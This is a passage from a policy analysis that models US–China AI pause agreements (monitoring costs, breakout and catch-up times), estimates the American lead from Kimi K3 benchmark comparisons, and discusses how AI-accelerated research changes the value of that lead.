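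A leader that wants to survive a breakout attempt needs much more monitoring. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below β, it needs an m of at least ln(1/β)/w. The table applies this formula to Gan's numbers. The gain from cooperation, which has to offset the burden of monitoring, is 1.5.

| Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds | Average time to a discovery at the start, months | Cost to each state at the start | Cost to each state after two years |
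|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (deterrence only) | 31 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 17 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 9 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

Even if the states spent their whole gain on monitoring from the first day, a breakout would succeed 51 percent of the time. For that figure to be 10 percent at the start of the pause, the price of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to about 8.

Gan's baseline agreement would usually fail Nitze's test of a timely response, even while it deterred cheating. A leader that merely dislikes being overtaken might accept such an agreement for its deterrent effect, but a leader that could not recover from being overtaken needs a good chance of discovering the violation in time to respond.

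### What would make an agreement last longer

Cheaper monitoring extends the pause because both states can buy more monitoring. A faster response also extends the pause. For several combinations, Gan calculated the last month in which the states would cooperate.

| Price of monitoring | Instant response | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (half) | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| 27 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
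| 54 (double) | Never | Never | Never |

At the middle price, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. If a government takes two months to believe the evidence and restart its laboratories, the agreement would last less than a year. At half the price with an instant response, the limit is 31.8 months, because after that too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a follower to catch up before the leader restarts.

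The states could also agree to do the same amount of safety research during the pause. Gan's simulation suggests that speeding up the follower's research to match the leader's would reduce the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer as long as that cost rises by no more than 27 percent.

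A leader can also lengthen the window by slowing the follower, either by denying it chips or by protecting the leader's own models and methods. If the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. The next table gives Gan's results for larger changes. The risks are for a leader that pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead, while the follower races. If both raced, the risk would be 80 percent.

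| Change to the follower | Catch-up time, months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 | 24% |
| Its own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 18% |

Halving diffusion helps most, but the policies differ in difficulty, and Gan does not estimate what they would cost. The table also understates the benefit of slower chip growth later in a pause. In the 12-point example, if research capacity grew half as fast, the follower's own research would add 0.8 points a month after two years instead of 1.6, and catching up would take 8.2 months instead of 5.2.

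A leader gains less from slowing its own research if its rival keeps racing. Gan found that a leader could devote as little as 0.85 percent of its compute to capability research and still finish first. By the end, however, its catch-up time would be close to zero, and it would no longer be able to respond to a surprise. Some domestic safety rules would raise the global risk. A monthly limit on risk, for example, would reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent but raise the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader would slow down when systems are most dangerous and the follower would catch up.

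Another solution is to adjust the limits as the pause continues. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time or an earlier date for restarting. *AI breakout time* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes fixing the time a cheater would need to build a dangerous model, instead of the capability it is allowed to have. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this approach, aiming to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. For AI, the post recommends a minimum of two to three years between permitted models and dangerous ones. If chips accumulated or somebody leaked a more efficient method, the authorities would destroy the most capable models or reduce the number of chips each developer could hold.

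The target is long because the estimate could be badly wrong. If a cheater that was expected to need three years needed only one, governments would still have some time to act. Most of the progress in Gan's scenario would be too fast to meet this target, since going from automated programming to superhuman science takes only 18 months. A pause that began at that point would probably have to cut the number of chips sharply as well as halt research.

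### Near-equals

The follower in the baseline does little research of its own. Its laboratories advance at the pace that 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, and the rest of its speed comes from copying. Gan also considers followers that are still six months behind but rely more on their own research.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start, months | After two years, months | Last month of cooperation |
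|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 12.0 | 5.74 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 3.55 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.60 | 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 | 1.71 | Never |
| None, with the same compute as the leader | 4.4 | 1.22 | Never |

The last follower catches up in about a third of the baseline time, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either state would pay for.

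For a follower that copies nothing, the catch-up time depends on its lag of L months, the date d of the breakout, and its research capacity κ as a fraction of the leader's:

catch-up time = 12 × log₂[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × 2^(−d/12) / κ].

A lead in compute can therefore substitute for a lead in models. To reach the critical window of 6.89 months at the start, a leader must be 11.6 months ahead of a rival with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter as much.

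If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, so an agreement with the equal-compute follower would become possible. But under the formula, the agreement would last only about five months. A one-month delay in responding would use up the whole margin.

For two states with the same capability as well as the same compute, the window depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Let D be that lead, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start. The window is then

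12 × log₂[1 + (2^(D/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)].

| Lead needed to be decisive | Window after a year, months | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.26 | Never |
| 9 months | 5.08 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 7.02 | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 11.24 | 22.8 |

If a lead must reach 18 months to be decisive, two equal states can cooperate for longer than the leader and follower in the baseline. Near-equals are therefore not always less tolerant of cheating, because a state that fears only a very large lead may have more than a year to respond. Nobody knows how large a decisive lead in AI would be, and two governments could reasonably disagree about it.

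A wider lead can also make an agreement harder to keep, because a follower that expects to lose a race gets little from an equal pause that ends with the leader still ahead. In the baseline, each state expects half the control after either a race or a successful pause. If the leader instead expects 60 percent and the follower 40, the follower gains less from cooperation and is more tempted to break out. The critical window then rises to 11.15 months, and cooperation ends in month 2.9. If the leader expects 55 percent, cooperation ends in month 10.8.

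Gan varies the catch-up time and the shares of control separately, but a bigger lead would probably increase both, giving the leader more time to discover cheating and the follower more reason to cheat. His results don't show which effect would be larger. This is a serious gap in the argument that larger leads make states more tolerant, because the leader might need some of the extra time to cope with a more determined rival.

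### How far to trust month 18.9

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the model's payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration and says are not supported by evidence. Raising the value of strategic control from 4 to 5 lengthens the critical window to about 8.1 months and ends cooperation earlier, at about month 14. Lowering it to 3 shortens the window to 4.6 months and delays the end to about month 30. If the value falls below about 2.7, a state that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

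By contrast, the length of the full-speed advance has little effect on when cooperation ends. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months, with the same initial lag and catch-up time, moves the end only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The finding that the window shrinks is therefore firmer than the estimate of when it becomes too short.

The game also assumes lower risks than the rest of the model. It puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent, while Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a later race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader would be willing to restart. Cooperation is therefore possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a less dangerous scenario, with a 28 percent risk from a race, the threat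 is credible from the first day. But the states have less to gain from pausing, and at the baseline price they stop cooperating almost immediately.

How much a pause helps depends on what happens after a state reaches the final level. Gan usually assumes that the first state to get there ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI to prevent the other from causing harm. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause reduces the risk of catastrophe to 7 percent. If the second state instead completes its programme, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent.

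Gan's baseline also favours long agreements by assuming that inspectors have 12 months to catch the leader cheating at any point in the pause, even though the leader's compute is growing. If that time shrinks too, and progress equivalent to the first 12 months at full speed would be decisive, cooperation ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The follower's fear that the leader will cheat would then determine how long the agreement lasts.

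Gan also assumes that every discovery is true and public, so officials never argue over ambiguous evidence or restart a race because of a false alarm. He measures monitoring by the number of discoveries per month but does not connect that number to any particular inspection system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, does not specify how to respond once inspectors have detected a violation. It relies on a single analysis for its claim that a hidden facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be detectable. The two papers together do not show how much a given set of sensors and inspectors would lengthen Gan's agreement.

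The assumption that matters most for tolerance is that a follower wins by passing the frozen leader. In Gan's calibration, though, the follower still finishes second. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen level after 12 months. It then has nobody to copy, so its research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. The leader restarts on schedule with three years of accumulated chips, overtakes the follower, and reaches the final level first, in month 39.6.

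If finishing first were all that mattered, this leader could tolerate three years of undetected cheating. The 12-month limit applies only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as coerce the leader or disable its data centres before the leader restarted.

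## The Kimi K3 releases: how uncertain estimates of the American lead are

Gan based his model of a pause on a judgement that the United States was 4 to 8 months ahead of China in AI. Most such estimates come from comparing the test scores of released models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gave outsiders two good chances to make this comparison in 2026, when it released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Estimates of how far the best Chinese models lagged that year ranged from about two to seven months, and the difference could decide whether the leader would survive a rival's covert project.

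Both Kimi models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the models. The leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through their developers' servers.

### Moonshot's scores and a government test

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July with results on 35 benchmarks, or standard tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked K3 third in the world. On these figures, the American lead was small.

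A week later, two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a much less flattering assessment of K3's skill at cyberattack, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gave the model 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working attack. The other was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table adds the leading American models' average ExploitBench score from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability* (Shen, 2026).

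| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10, for the best two |

AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores reflect what the developers or their government could do with those models, which is the right comparison for a national lead. But they could run only a few tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found K3 well behind on the hardest tasks. It attributed the gap more to K3's difficulty keeping a long operation on course than to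 missing knowledge.

### How a score becomes a lag

To convert these results into a lead in months, analysts first combine several tests into a single scale. On the scale that AISI and CAISI use, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to 91 percent. Analysts then find the first leading model that reached the follower's score and count the months between the two release dates.

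The answer depends on the test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has at least five published matches. They come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a separate assessment by CAISI, and an online tracker by yaroslavvb, *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| What the test measured | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
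|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber ability, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long network attacks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The estimates also don't divide neatly by whether they measure general or cyber ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in cyber, but AISI's cyber estimates alone differ by almost three months. AISI gives less weight to the longer one because it is based on fewer tests.

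When progress is steady, a shortcut gives the lag directly:

lag = capability gap / leader's progress per month.

Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open models were behind closed models by an average of 8 points on its general index, which it equated to four months. This implies that closed models were gaining about 2 points a month. If they had been gaining 3, the same 8-point gap would have been a lag of only 2.7 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the leader has sped up, even though the follower is no closer in ability.

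Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a version of the catch-up calculation for exponential growth. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. The length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in 3.1 months if closed models stopped improving and open models did not slow down.

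### K3.1 Pro and a gap that keeps resetting

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4).

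Independent tests supported that claim. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 67 percent for K3.1 Pro, up from 13 percent for K3. On Artificial Analysis' general index, which combines ten tests, K3.1 Pro scored 55, up from K3's 44. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that three American flagship models scored 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

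The improvement was uneven. K3.1 Pro gained only 2 percentage points on a physics test, and in Moonshot's own comparison it trailed the two American models by 25 to 30 points in scientific computing. Depending on the task, China was level, slightly behind or far behind.

K3.1 Pro also shows how much a developer can improve a model in three months without training a new one from scratch. An agreement that restricted only new large training runs might not cover an advance of this size.

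The next table shows how the gap between the best closed and best open models on the Artificial Analysis index has changed. The October figures come from 佘's commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), and the last figures come from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Gap in index points |
|---|---|
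| 1 September | 3 |
| October, before K3.1 Pro | 12 |
| October, counting K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| 4 December | 11 to 12 |

Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests during this period, so the points are not strictly comparable, but an estimate made in late October would have looked very different from one made six weeks earlier or later. Trend lines do not remove this problem. In mid-2026 the software company Doubleword extended a trend line in *Prediction* (2026) and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Another analyst measured the lag on that date at 93 days.

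### Three months or six to seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. The lag was 52 days on 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro, and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. By the time of the analysis it had grown to 93 days, because Moonshot had released nothing newer. The best closed model had by then reached 368.

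Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months covers only cyberattack capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the estimate to 16 October, a week before K3.1 Pro came out.

| | Raschka | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 93 days | 6 to 7 months |
| Ability | General | Cyberattack |
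| Follower | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 |
| Date | 3 December | 16 October |

Testing K3.1 Pro on cyberattack helps to separate these differences. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it comparable to an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. That is a lag of four to five months at release, compared with about two on Raschka's general measure. The lag is five to six months if measured to early December, as Raschka's headline figure is. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect a real difference, with Moonshot's model further behind in cyberattack than in general work.

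Neither figure is precise. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI's cyber index combines about 15 benchmarks. Epoch AI used it to estimate that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

### Why the national lead may be different

Both countries have models that nobody outside the developer can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If each company tests a model privately before releasing it, then

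true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay.

Suppose the Chinese model was released three months after the American one, and the American developer had held its model back for three months and the Chinese developer for one. The true lag is then five months. If the Chinese developer had instead held its model back for five months, the true lag would be one month. A covert project is in effect a model with a very long release delay, and outsiders would have nothing to measure.

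Comparing open models with closed ones is also an imperfect way to compare countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro, even though the leading closed models were also American. A Chinese company could likewise keep its best model closed, so the best open Chinese model shows only a minimum for what China can do.

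Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public data but 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks. Tuning is a likely reason for the difference, although the private benchmarks may also measure different skills. AISI thinks its own results slightly overstate how far behind open models are, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

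Old tests also make estimates of the lead less accurate. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, so their scores barely differed, although one model was much better at building attacks. Replacing such tests makes it harder to compare models over time, but the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that using one fixed set of tests is the wrong way to track the gap.

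### Distillation and the time to catch up

Distillation, a form of diffusion, means training a model on a rival model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, and suggests that this might explain why K3 did worse at cyberattack than in other areas. The AISI and CAISI assessment did not make that connection. According to 佘, Moonshot replied that K3's gains came mainly from its own design innovations. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

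The dispute matters more for the catch-up time than for the lag. Copied abilities still reduce the lag, but a follower that depends on copying slows down when the leader stops. The AI Futures Project thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development. If the true lag is only three months, Gan's formula implies that this estimate requires 98 percent of Chinese progress to come from diffusion. If Moonshot's account is even partly true, the catch-up time is shorter.

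### The lead in compute

The American lead in compute is much larger and easier to describe than the lead in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025) surveyed 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their computing power and China about 15 percent. These shares are a rough guide to late 2026, since the survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and the stock has grown greatly since. Chinese factories are unlikely to have closed the gap, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia. The survey also counted machines by location, so China's share excludes any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

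Under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns to compute, a leader with five times as much compute is only about 2.2 times as fast, but the advantage still matters in a pause. By Gan's formula, a follower who is three months behind and can no longer copy anything would catch up in 2.6 months with equal compute, but in 5.3 months with a fifth as much. A follower seven months behind would take 5.0 months with equal compute and 9.6 months with a fifth as much.

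But China would not need to match the whole American stock of chips to attempt a breakout. Both countries use many of their chips to serve customers, and a government could concentrate its share on one project.

### From a range of lags to a range of tolerance

Suppose the American lag estimate ranges from three to seven months, and responding to a discovered violation takes two months. The table gives the resulting response windows. In the first column, the rival keeps its full pace after the leader stops, so the catch-up time equals the lag. The other two columns use Gan's simple formula for a rival that relies on diffusion.

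| Calendar lag | Rival keeps its full pace | Half its progress was diffusion | 80% was diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 month | 2.2 months | 4.0 months |
| 5 months | 3.0 months | 4.9 months | 8.1 months |
| 7 months | 5.0 months | 7.7 months | 12.1 months |

The longest lag is a little over twice the shortest, but the longest window is twelve times the shortest. Inspectors who need six months to find a covert project would find it in time in three of the nine cases, and in none of the cases with a three-month lag. These windows apply at the start of a pause, before either state has added more chips.

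The government must also decide which lag counts. If it fears a sudden cyberattack on its data centres, it should look at the cyber lag, which is longer. If it fears that a rival will use AI to speed up AI research, coding may matter most, and K3.1 Pro was nearly level with the best American models at coding when it came out.

### What it costs to be wrong

A state that overestimates its lead may not discover a rival's breakout until after the breakout has succeeded, while one that underestimates its lead pays for unnecessary inspections or refuses an agreement it could have survived.

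Gan's illustrative payoffs let us compare the two mistakes. Suppose the leader must choose between a pause and a race without knowing whether its window is one month or twelve. Enough monitoring for the shorter window would lower its payoff by 10.3, about seven times what cooperation gains, so the leader can justify only the amount of monitoring that the longer window requires.

| Leader's choice | Payoff if the window is 12 months | Payoff if it is 1 month |
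|---|---|---|
| Sign, with monitoring for a 12-month window | 1.64 | about −0.24 |
| Race | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the leader signs and the window is short, the follower cheats, because it has a 97 percent chance of completing a breakout before anyone finds it. The leader has also paid for the monitoring. Signing when the window is short leaves the leader about 1.24 worse off than racing, while racing when the window is long leaves it 0.64 worse off than signing. It should therefore sign only if it is at least 66 percent sure that the window is long. At even odds it should plan for the short window, even though the two windows average more than six months.

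Wrongly refusing to sign a pause agreement is the less harmful mistake, but it is still serious because a race in Gan's game is four times as likely as a joint pause to end in catastrophe. A government that is more afraid of a race therefore needs less certainty about its lead before it signs.

For the trailing state, the dangerous error is to underestimate the lead. Suppose China believes that a twelve-month American lead would be decisive and that it would need two months to respond. If it is three months behind, it can tolerate seven months of secret American progress, but if it is seven months behind, it can tolerate only three. A cautious Chinese government would therefore assume that the American lead is long and that the best American models are still secret, while a cautious American government would assume that the lead is short. Each would then demand stricter inspection than a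 mid-range estimate of the lead would justify.

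## AI that speeds up AI research: what faster growth does to a lead

An estimate of the American lead in months doesn't measure how much capability those months represent. Developers now use AI to write code, run experiments and find faults in new models, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. If each better model speeds up work on its successor, progress compounds in a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. This loop can make a six-month lead safer or more fragile, depending on which state benefits from it.

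### The same lag, a larger gap

If capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader's advantage over the follower, as a ratio, is

2^(calendar lag / doubling time).

| Calendar lag | Capability doubles every 6 months | Capability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 16 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the ratio, so a longer lag grows in importance more than a short one.

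Capability has no natural unit, but the length of the tasks a model can complete, which METR measures, gives a rough idea of actual growth rates. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post analysing METR's data, put growth in task length at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The doubling time fell from 7.6 months to 3.6, so the gap in task length produced by a six-month lag rose from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 3.2. According to the post, growth was likely to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

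### Three situations with the same lag

Suppose two states both double their AI capability every six months and the leader is six months ahead, which makes it twice as capable. AI then speeds up the leader's research so that its capability doubles every three months, while the follower's pace stays the same. After six months at the new pace, the leader is four times as capable as the follower, but its lead measured in time is still six months.

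The table shows what happens if both states then agree to halt and the follower cheats. It leaves out copying and assumes the leader needs two months to respond.

| Situation | Leader's advantage at the halt | Catch-up time | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state has accelerated | 2 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| Only the leader has accelerated | 4 times | 12 months | 10 months |
| Both have accelerated, six months apart | 4 times | 6 months | 4 months |
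| Only the leader had accelerated, but the follower does so four months into its covert project | 4 times | 8 months | 6 months |

When only the leader accelerates, it can tolerate much more cheating, because the laggard has two doublings to make up and still needs six months for each. The laggard can tolerate much less. Suppose it believes that a rival eight times as capable could dictate terms. Before the acceleration, the leader would have needed a year of secret work to go from twice as capable as the laggard to eight times. Now it needs three months to go from four times to eight. If the laggard takes two months to respond, the time it has to detect the secret work shrinks from ten months to one.

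When both states accelerate, the leader has as much time as before to respond before the follower draws level, but a late response leaves it further behind. If the response takes effect two months after the follower draws level, the follower is by then 26 percent more capable than the leader at the old pace and 59 percent at the faster one.

A secret acceleration is dangerous because the leader plans for the wrong catch-up time. The leader in the last row thinks it has ten months to find a covert project. If inspectors find one in month 10 and the response takes effect in month 12, the follower by then has been ahead for four months and is 2.5 times as capable. Inspectors would therefore need to know how much of its AI research a rival has automated, as well as how many chips it has.

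### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that a leading developer has accelerated comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent more than eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

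The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

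METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

This range matters to a leader that fears a follower will secretly speed up its research. Suppose the follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the old pace, and the leader's response takes two months. If AI makes the follower's research 1.3 times as fast from the first day, the leader has a window of about 7.2 months in which to start responding. The window shrinks to four months at twice the old pace and two months at three times the old pace.

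Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models are also consistent with progress having jumped once and then continued at its old rate. That explanation is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included. A foreign government that tests only public models might learn of an acceleration months after it began.

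Anthropic's own statements would have left it unclear whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If an agreement tied its limits to such a threshold, rival governments would face the same dispute.

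Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers accelerate. An inspector from a rival state would need much the same information to judge how quickly a breakout could happen. The Soviet Union similarly objected to test-ban inspectors because they might have discovered the military targets it was hiding.

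### Google's contrary finding

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

In an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement ran without people.

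Both accounts could be accurate. AI can speed up many research tasks while a slower task still limits overall progress, and the effect may have grown after Google wrote its report. Frequent releases are weak evidence either way, because a company can release smaller improvements more often without improving any faster.

Independent measurements are also mixed. Epoch AI found that the best models had improved at a steady rate since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared. They improved more than twice as fast as models without reasoning, but the pace increased only once. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Epoch AI's tests still showed no recent speed-up in August 2026.

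A national average can also accelerate when no company has. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. METR avoided this problem in its main estimate by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

Most of the tests that METR and Epoch AI use have answers that a computer can check, but research also requires judgement about what is worth trying. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results for public models on both kinds of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of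 the designs useful. IFP cites a more favourable result from Anthropic. Given five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent.

### Whether the acceleration would continue

According to IFP, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, while in a simple METR forecast, more than 99 percent of research tasks are automated in 2032. Even full automation might only keep progress at its current pace, because improvements become harder to find.

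Forethought, a British research organisation, developed a widely discussed model of this contest. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson imagine that AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces still better software. The result depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest version, with r constant, each doubling of software takes

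2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. If it is below 1, progress slows down.

The next table starts with a doubling time of three months. The last column shows the leader's advantage, after five doublings, over a follower that takes the same path six months later.

| r | Length of the fifth doubling | Advantage from a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.8 months | 1.5 times |
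| 1.0 | 3 months | 4 times |
| 1.2 | 1.9 months | 7 times |
| 2.0 | 0.75 months | 19 times |

A small change in r therefore greatly changes what a six-month lead is worth. Forethought's later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 but considered values from 0.4 to 3.6. It estimated about a 60 percent chance that the acceleration would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. No acceleration could continue forever, because software can get only so much performance out of a given set of chips.

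Critics think the supply of chips would stop the acceleration much earlier. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this idea with data from four AI developers. They found that extra research labour could largely replace compute in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

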